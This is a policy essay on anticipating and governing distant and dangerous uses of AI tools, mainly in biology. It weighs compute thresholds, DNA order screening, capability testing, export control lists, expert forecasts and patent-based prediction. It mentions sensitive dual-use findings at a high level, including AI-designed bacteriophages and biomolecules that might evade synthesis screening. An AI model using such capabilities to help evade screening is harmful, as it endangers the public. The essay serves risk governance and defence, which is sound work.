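A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule would have missed most biological models. Those for which Epoch AI could find a figure took between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations to train, so only models near the top of that range would have qualified. A threshold based on computing power makes sense for chatbots, whose abilities depend heavily on it. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether the abilities of biological tools do too, and Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data limits these tools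 more than computing power does.

At a hackathon in April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues looked for newer rules. They checked 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents against what protein-design tools produce. None created an enforceable duty that applies before someone makes a physical product. California's AI law covers large developers and isn't specific to biology, while Britain's Biological Security Strategy recognises the risk but imposes no requirements. The finding is provisional because the team worked quickly and had no independent legal review.

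In August 2026, Sherwood Randall was still urging the federal government, in the Belfer Center report *Deterrence by Resilience*, to create a regulatory framework and require biosecurity tests before deployment. Even this proposal would apply only to advanced models above set levels of computing and biological capability, so it would leave out most narrow tools.

Governments have paid more attention to a later step, when someone orders synthetic DNA. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes the first serious bipartisan bill in the United States to require screening of these orders. Screening is especially useful for distant spillovers because the company can check a sequence for danger without knowing whether it was designed with a protein model or with software adapted from astronomy. But screening can only catch threats that involve an order for DNA, and the National Academies report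 *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* warns that existing tools can design some simple biomolecules that might get past it.

### How much testing is worthwhile?

Pannu and colleagues want developers to test biological models before release for a short list of dangerous capabilities, starting with those that could contribute to a pandemic. They base the list on categories that governments and scientists already use to oversee risky research. When they wrote, researchers had fully demonstrated only one of the capabilities they gave as examples.

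Pannu and colleagues argue against building tests around lists of particular pathogens. Such lists are easy to follow, but biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, and a list can create a false sense of security about anything not on it. They also cite an earlier National Academies panel, which concluded that it was futile to predict exactly how someone would misuse biology.

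A capability test doesn't depend on that prediction, so it could detect some spillovers that nobody had foreseen. If a technique from astronomy made a biological model much better at something on the list, the model's score would rise even if the testers had never heard of the technique. The test would still miss a gain in an ability that isn't on the list, or in a tool nobody thought to test.

In a 2025 report requested by the US Department of Defense, the National Academies were fairly reassuring about what current tools can do. Their committee found that designers still needed a lot of laboratory testing because the tools had limited ability to predict how viruses cause disease and spread. It thought better tools or automated laboratories could remove this bottleneck, and it recommended monitoring for early signs. For example, if researchers collect a new type of dataset, governments should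 watch for the abilities that a model trained on it might gain. The committee also emphasised benefits such as detecting outbreaks and developing treatments. An earlier review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), similarly found no immediate risk from the tools of the time and described much of the research as speculative.

The tools have improved since then. Aharony reports that researchers used Evo 2 to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the 285 designs they made worked. This is a substantial advance, though such viruses can be far simpler than those that cause human disease. The advance suggests that a reassuring assessment of biological tools should include a date for repeating it.

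Pannu and colleagues' proposal is compatible with the National Academies' findings, since a tool with limited abilities today may still be worth testing regularly. The sharper disagreement is over what controls would cost and who would pay. A frontier developer can pay for a safety team, but a university group with one doctoral student probably can't. If a thorough assessment took one specialist two weeks, assessing all 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey would take 46 years of work. Assessing only the 13 Red tools would take six months. That is a good reason to screen tools first, as RAND does. But any quick screen has to rely on known warning signs, and a tool with a dangerous use in a distant field may not have any.

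Restricting access would be more burdensome than testing. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) warns that limits on open tools would hamper legitimate research. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that the tools and datasets RAND wants to protect also contribute to medical advances. Defensive researchers could be among the worst affected, because vaccine design requires models that represent pathogens well. According to the Belfer Center, excessive rules could slow American biomedical research, while weak ones could allow catastrophic misuse.

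NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* describes a compromise called managed access, in which developers sort tools by risk and verify that users of the riskier ones have a legitimate purpose. This could work well against someone who plans to misuse a tool, if copies aren't already circulating. It would do little about spillover through a legitimate user, whose harmless work someone else might later use dangerously.

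Testing whether a model trained without viral sequences can still handle viruses, as Aharony suggests, would be fairly inexpensive and could resolve some of the uncertainty. The model might learn enough from other organisms, because all life shares some ancestry. If it does, leaving out viral data achieves little, and developers could stop relying on it. If it doesn't, governments could protect a few sensitive datasets without restricting most biologists. Aharony also acknowledges that the effort may be unnecessary, either because general-purpose AI replaces specialised biological models or because laboratory work remains the real barrier.

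### Outside biology

Biologists have an easier starting point than people in most other fields, because they have spent decades discussing which kinds of research could cause a disaster. Drug chemistry benefits from some of this work. Epoch AI's survey and the Global Risk Index both include programs that design small molecules, and frontier developers test whether their own models can help with chemical weapons.

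The rest of chemistry is harder to fit into such a list. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) includes a section on how AI could amplify risks during chemical discovery, but it concentrates on general-purpose models. It contrasts these with specialised programs such as machine-learned interatomic potentials, which estimate the forces between atoms. Chemists can use those estimates to study batteries, catalysts and many other materials. An assessor who rated only the program's function would find nothing dangerous in estimating forces. To judge the risk, the assessor would have to consider every material that somebody might develop with the program.

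Export rules, which predate modern AI, are the most established controls on materials and engineering software. The US Commerce Control List covers some specialised software, though Manlangit and colleagues found that it doesn't clearly include AI model weights or general protein-design programs. In August 2022 the Commerce Department added software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a new type of transistor. Officials could write that rule, like Cocom's limit on the number of axes in a machine tool, because they already knew which use they were worried about.

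## How could distant uses be anticipated, and how well has that worked?

Nobody has found a reliable way to predict what a tool will make possible in a distant field. Governments have listed sensitive technologies, experts have rated them, and economists have modelled how progress spreads between fields. These methods have worked best for uses that somebody already had in mind. Other safeguards need less foresight because they either act after a new use appears or protect a step that many routes to harm share.

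### Inventors who misjudged their inventions

The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of America's main telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser, explaining that light waves had never been important to communications. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. By the early 1990s, cables that sent laser light through glass fibres could carry nearly 1.5 million.

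Rosenberg collected many such cases. Guglielmo Marconi expected people to use radio for private messages, for example between ships, and didn't think of broadcasting. When Bell Labs announced the transistor, the *New York Times* covered it in a column of radio news and suggested it might lead to better hearing aids. As late as 1956, the computing pioneer Howard Aiken said that if the same basic machine could both solve differential equations and prepare a department store's bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered".

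One reason for these mistakes is that inventions usually start out crude. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long, so it was reasonable to expect few buyers for such machines. Forecasters failed to see how much computers would improve. An invention may also depend on another that isn't ready. Lasers were no use for telephone calls until engineers had developed suitable glass fibre, and even an excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry didn't discuss the fibre. Many inventors are also trying to solve a narrow problem. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines, so its builders had no reason to think about powering ships.

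In *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, Bresnahan adds that an early inventor may lack the knowledge to anticipate later uses, because people tend to know the technical needs of their own business but not those of other industries. Edward Groth, for instance, had no reason to know how marine biologists identified individual sharks.

Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal and says he chose very important innovations, so his cases, like the histories of machine tools, can't show how often people predict uses correctly. Sometimes someone other than the inventor foresaw the use. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little education, imagined radio bringing music and news into every home, and his company, RCA, made that happen. The group that proposed in 2019 to build an Olympiad-winning AI with Lean was also right, years in advance. An assessor who asks only a tool's makers about its uses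 may miss uses that other people foresee.

Late discovery matters because technologies become harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built factories, jobs and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalls that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

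Collingridge still thought some control was possible. He expected people to make mistakes, so he wanted them to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct. For software, this advice favours keeping a tool on the developer's own servers at first, because nobody can recall published copies.

### Control lists as forecasts

A control list names goods and knowledge that exporters can't sell abroad without permission. To write one, officials have to forecast what a buyer could do with each item. Cocom, the Cold War group that Toshiba Machine deceived, had separate lists for nuclear goods, munitions and dual-use items. Wrubel notes that all its members had to agree to any restriction.

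In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, recommended paying more attention to the ability to make things. As Wrubel summarises it, the Bucy report gave priority to three kinds of export:

- detailed instructions for designing and manufacturing something
- "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection or testing
- products that come with sophisticated information about how to operate or apply them

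Learning to manufacture computers gives someone far more capability than buying one, because they can make thousands and then design better ones. Controls on keystone equipment could therefore cover some distant uses, including products that no official has thought of. But the equipment that can make the most products is also needed by the most legitimate businesses. For example, a nineteenth-century government that restricted turret lathes to limit gun-making would also have restricted the making of sewing machines and bicycles.

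Congress adopted much of this approach in 1979 and told the Pentagon to compile a list of militarily critical technologies. The list soon ran to hundreds of pages. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the Pentagon's lists of critical technologies rarely informed export decisions.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's secret nuclear programme relied partly on industrial goods not covered by the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. In 1992 the group agreed on a dual-use list that included some general industrial equipment, such as certain machine tools. The list was worthwhile because it made it harder for others to buy such goods for a secret nuclear programme, but the group wrote it only after Iraq had already done so.

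The United States has also tried to define the kind of technology that enables others. A 2018 law required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. In 2020 the Commerce Department asked the public how it should define foundational technologies. Two years later, it stopped trying to separate them from emerging ones, because a technology could fit either label and the distinction was holding up new controls. Although officials couldn't agree on a general test for whether a technology was foundational, they continued to restrict specific items with known military or strategic importance, including chip-design software in August 2022.

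### Expert ratings

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, wanted a more systematic way to decide which new technologies needed attention. For *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), he had specialists use the same questions to assess 14 current technologies in biology and chemistry. They rated each one high, medium or low on two sets of criteria, according to Michael Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*.

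| Risk of misuse | How easily it can be governed |
|---|---|
| Who can get the technology | How mature it is |
| How easy it is to misuse | How many scientific disciplines it combines |
| How much harm misuse could do | Whether it consists mainly of equipment or information |
| How soon misuse could happen | How fast it is advancing |
| | How far it has spread internationally |

Only one of the 14 technologies ranked high on both risk and governability, and Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak made it the top priority. Five others had a mix of high and medium scores. The method shows policymakers where to start and keeps them from wasting effort on a serious risk that no rule could reduce.

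Moodie points out that the ratings had to be subjective, so an equally expert group might have produced different priorities. He is more critical of the book's advice on next steps, because it gives policymakers very little help in choosing measures for a particular technology. Sprinkle (2013), reviewing *Innovation, Dual use, and Security*, praises the common structure but notes that it made some chapters repetitive. One contributor objected to the distinction between equipment and information, because DNA is a physical material that encodes information.

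The book offers mixed lessons about anticipating distant uses. Years before AlphaFold, the experts placed protein engineering among the five technologies in the second tier, so they had identified a field that would become important. But the 14 technologies didn't include machine learning, which later transformed protein engineering. A panel that rates biological and chemical technologies may identify a sensitive field but miss a tool from another field that will soon change it. The framework remained influential, and the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) lists several of the framework's criteria as relevant to its own assessment.

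A historical chapter in the book describes how a compound designed as an insecticide became a chemical weapon. This happened only because people in government and industry worked to bring it about. Tucker took the case as evidence that misuse isn't built into a technology. If he is right, an expert who examines only a technology's features is missing part of what determines its uses. Yet his framework assumes that somebody will want to misuse each technology, because he thought there was too little evidence to predict motives. Moodie objects that this assumption oversimplifies the problem.

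### Horizon scans

AI changes too quickly for a single book to stay current, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, publishes a scan of AI and biology every six months. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, each scan draws on published research, interviews with roughly 10 to 20 experts and comments from a working group. NTI invites earlier participants back and adds new ones.

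For the first scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran (2026) consulted 21 experts in late 2025. They expected AI agents to get much better at using biological tools within 6 to 18 months, and thought systems that run experiments, learn from the results and choose the next experiments would probably arrive in the same period. By the second scan, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had used GPT-5 to design and carry out 36,000 experiments in such a loop. That prediction was good, though experts added that automated laboratories still handled specific workflows and lacked a human researcher's flexibility.

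The second scan also shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Its interviews ended in early April 2026, and the experts described recent progress in biological tools as continued refinement. Within weeks, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Teran added a section headed "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities". On one new test of biological data analysis, Mythos solved 30% of the problems that a panel of experts couldn't.

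The largest jump was in cybersecurity, which was outside the experts' field. Teran notes that cybersecurity still matters to biology, for example because laboratories and biological databases depend on secure computers. The scan could account for the jump only after it happened. More frequent scans would shorten the delay, but experts in one field will probably still be late to notice some changes in another.

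The scans are also hard to score. A prediction of "significant improvements" gives no probability and no measure of success, so readers can't easily count misses or false alarms. The experts disagreed about important questions too, including whether better algorithms could make up for biology's incomplete data.

Numerical forecasts are easier to check. In a 2025 trial, researchers tested whether language models helped beginners complete three basic laboratory tasks. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of beginners would complete all three (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

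| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected five times as many AI-assisted beginners to succeed as actually did. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Only 17 virologists made forecasts, so the gap between the groups could be partly chance.

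Experts have also underestimated how soon a capability would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most didn't expect a language model to match a top team of virologists on a set of troubleshooting questions until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

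These experts underestimated how well models would answer questions and overestimated how much the answers would help a beginner in a laboratory, so an assessor can't correct expert forecasts by always adjusting them toward more risk or always toward less. The experts were also making short-range predictions about their own field. Their forecasts about a tool from a field they don't follow would probably be worse.

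### Predicting progress from patents

Economists have tried to forecast innovation from patent citations, without asking experts. They treat technical fields as a network in which patents in one field cite, and presumably build on, patents in others. If a field draws heavily on computing, for example, rapid progress in computing should help that field.

In *Innovation network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) used 1.8 million American patents to map which fields drew on which. They built the map from citations from 1975 to 1994, then combined it with recent patenting in the source fields to predict later patenting. Differences in patenting in the source fields explained 55% of the variation in patenting between fields in 1995–2004.

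That sounds impressive, but it is fairly easy to predict which fields will have many patents, because large fields usually stay large. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, attempted the harder job of predicting growth. They used nearly 10 million American patents in about 650 fields. Their model can be written as:

g = (a + β × n) / (1 − β × s)

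Here g is the growth of a field's patenting, a is the part of that growth that comes from the field's own research effort, and s is the share of the field's citations that go to its own patents. n is the sum of the other fields' growth, with each field weighted by the share of citations that go to it. β measures how strongly growth depends on existing knowledge, and Pichler and colleagues estimated it at 0.94 over ten years.

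Suppose a field makes half its citations to its own patents and half to those of one other field, and a takes its average ten-year value of 0.04. If the other field's patenting doubles in ten years, the model predicts that the first field's will roughly double too. If the other field doesn't grow at all, the first grows by only about 8%. (The model measures growth in logarithms, so a doubling counts as 0.69.)

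Pichler and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to data up to 2002 and forecasting patenting in each year from 2003 to 2017. They compared its forecasts with those of a standard method that extends each field's own trend.

| | Using only what was known in 2002 | Also given other fields' actual later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in error | 20 percentage points | 28 percentage points |
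| Fields with a better forecast on average | 63% | 86% |
| Fields with a significantly better forecast | 41% | 69% |
| Fields with a significantly worse forecast | 18% | 6% |

If the standard forecast missed the true number of patents by 50%, a 20-point reduction would leave an error of 30%. An assessor can't know how other fields will grow, so the middle column is the fair test. The network improved the forecast on average, but made it worse in more than a third of fields.

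Even a perfect forecast of this kind would predict only the amount of activity. A rise in patents on image analysis could come from better medical scans, cheaper cameras or a way to identify sharks, and the model can't distinguish these causes. It also relies on existing links between fields. If no patent in one field has ever cited another field, the model gives that connection a weight of zero, yet the first distant use of a tool is often such a connection.

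Pichler and colleagues also kept the set of fields fixed, so they ignored breakthrough technologies that create new fields. VoxEU's *Innovation network*, by Acemoglu and his co-authors, leaves open whether large leaps behave like the ordinary advances they studied. For risk assessment, patent forecasts are therefore most useful as a low-effort guide to where people should look. If several fields that feed into a sensitive one are growing quickly, an assessor has a reason to ask specialists what has changed.

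### Asking which bottleneck a model removes

An assessor can also start from a harmful outcome and work backwards. CSIS proposed in 2026 that tests of dangerous capabilities should record six things:

1. the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
2. who is trying to bring it about, and what they already have
3. which bottleneck the model removes or weakens
4. how this changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required
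5. which physical constraints and human tasks remain
6. whether the same ability also helps defenders

This approach requires less foresight than listing every possible use of a tool. The assessor only needs to know whether a tool eases a constraint that people have already identified, not where the tool came from. In the whale-shark case, the desired outcome was to follow individual animals over many years, and the bottleneck was recognising them in photographs. Someone trying to remove that bottleneck might have searched any field for pattern-matching methods. The remaining constraints included getting enough photographs and building a database.

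The fifth item is meant to prevent false alarms. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with people using only the internet. But the trial in Parry and colleagues' survey found no significant benefit when beginners had to do laboratory work. An assessor who recorded only the improved plans would have overstated the danger.

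CSIS's proposal is new and reports no trial in which assessors used all six questions and later checked their predictions. It would probably work best for harms that specialists have studied for decades, because assessors won't record the bottlenecks for an outcome that nobody has specified.

Secrecy also makes distant uses harder to anticipate, because the person best placed to notice that a new algorithm solves an old problem may be an astronomer or a games programmer who hasn't seen a confidential list of problems in dangerous research. Publishing the list would help them notice, but it could also help someone with bad intentions. A small group with access to the list could search new papers and software instead, though it would need expertise in a very wide range of fields.

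Answering the questions also doesn't settle when to act. An assessor may correctly find that a tool weakens a bottleneck and still have no rule for deciding whether to restrict it. Experts in Teran's second scan complained that the field had produced many evaluations without first agreeing how much risk was acceptable.

### Watching what people do with a tool

Doctors often discover new uses for a drug after it goes on sale. Rosenberg's example is beta-blockers, which companies introduced for two heart conditions and doctors later used for more than twenty conditions, including some unrelated to the heart. Nobody had to predict all of these uses, because doctors and researchers could observe what happened to patients.

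Developers and governments could monitor AI in a similar way. CSIS wants agencies that buy frontier systems to require repeated evaluations, incident reports, records of use, and a new assessment whenever performance changes substantially. These measures could detect uses that the original testers never considered, and would give developers real cases to add to their threat scenarios.

Monitoring is much harder when people can download a tool, because the developer may not know who has it. Assessors can still follow published papers and later tools that build on it, but these mostly come from people who want their work to be known. Monitoring will also be too late if a harmful use leaves no trace until it succeeds. Even a widely used product can have an important effect that people overlook for decades. Aspirin had been on the market for nearly a century before researchers established that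 it reduces heart attacks.

### Protecting steps that many routes share

Screening orders for synthetic DNA guards one step that many routes to biological harm share. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bipartisan bill that would require American suppliers to screen orders and verify customers' identities. Suppliers now follow a voluntary framework. CSIS reports that the government was due to update it in August 2025 and still hadn't finished a year later.

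Screening still requires some foresight. Current methods mostly look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and critics of the bill doubt that this will be enough as AI tools produce more unfamiliar designs. They want suppliers to explore methods that estimate what a sequence does. Carter and Wheeler, in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, suggest that design programs could attach a signed record of how someone created a design. Suppliers could use the record to judge the customer's purpose, but only if the makers of design tools cooperated.

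In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large epidemic caused by people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory task. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies had strong safeguards and governments required screening of DNA orders and customers. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about 89% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

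That is a large benefit, but the estimate combines several safeguards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of DNA screening. It also comes from the same experts who misjudged when models would reach an important level of ability, and nobody has been able to test the estimate against events.

Most fields don't have such a convenient shared step. Someone who uses new software to find flaws in computer systems may not need to order anything from a supplier.

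### Building defences first

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) argue in *Differential Technology Development* that governments and funders should consider the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies may make a dangerous technology safer, defend against its effects, or replace it with something less harmful. For example, a government can fund better vaccines without being able to predict who will start the next epidemic, or how.

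Some of this work is already under way. In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called for investment in AI-assisted disease surveillance, diagnostics and treatments. These would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money wouldn't be wasted if a feared misuse never happened. In cybersecurity, CSIS reports that automated systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs.

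A developer can also give defenders a head start with the same tool. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and offered it to selected cybersecurity partners. According to Teran, reports of unauthorised access appeared within days. The partners may still have fixed flaws in the meantime, but a developer can't assume such a lead will last.

Building defences requires less foresight than predicting a particular tool's uses, but someone still has to decide which broad dangers deserve money and which technologies reduce risk overall. A defensive technology can also have distant uses, just as methods developed for guns later served bicycle makers. Delaying a technology requires even more confidence, because it gives up benefits that may be as hard to predict as the harms.

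### Costs and false alarms

No study has compared all these approaches on the same cases, so the table gives only rough judgements.

| Approach | Main costs | False alarms | Effect on useful research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control lists | Licensing and enforcement | Many if the list is broad | Can slow trade and collaboration |
| Expert ratings and scans | Experts' time | Hard to count unless forecasts are numerical | Little, unless officials restrict a technology because of them |
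| Patent forecasts | Data and analysis | Many, since most fast-growing fields are harmless | Very little |
| Bottleneck questions | Trials and specialist judgement | Fewer if assessors record the remaining constraints | Little during the assessment |
| Watching use | Continuous review and some loss of privacy | Many, since misuse is rare | Can interrupt legitimate work |
| DNA synthesis screening | Checks on orders and customers | Some legitimate orders need review | Delays for some laboratories |
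| Building defences | Research, manufacturing and stockpiles | Some spending on threats that never appear | Mostly beneficial |

False alarms are a problem even for an accurate method, because harmful uses are rare. Suppose 10 projects in a million are dangerous, and a monitoring system flags 9 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless projects, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each dangerous project it finds. Checking each alarm for an hour would take about five years of full-time work. Halting every flagged project would be much worse, since some might be developing vaccines.

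The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends on what is done in response to a forecast. A patent forecast that is usually wrong may still be useful if it only prompts an assessor to phone a specialist, but it would be a poor reason to restrict a tool that thousands of researchers use.
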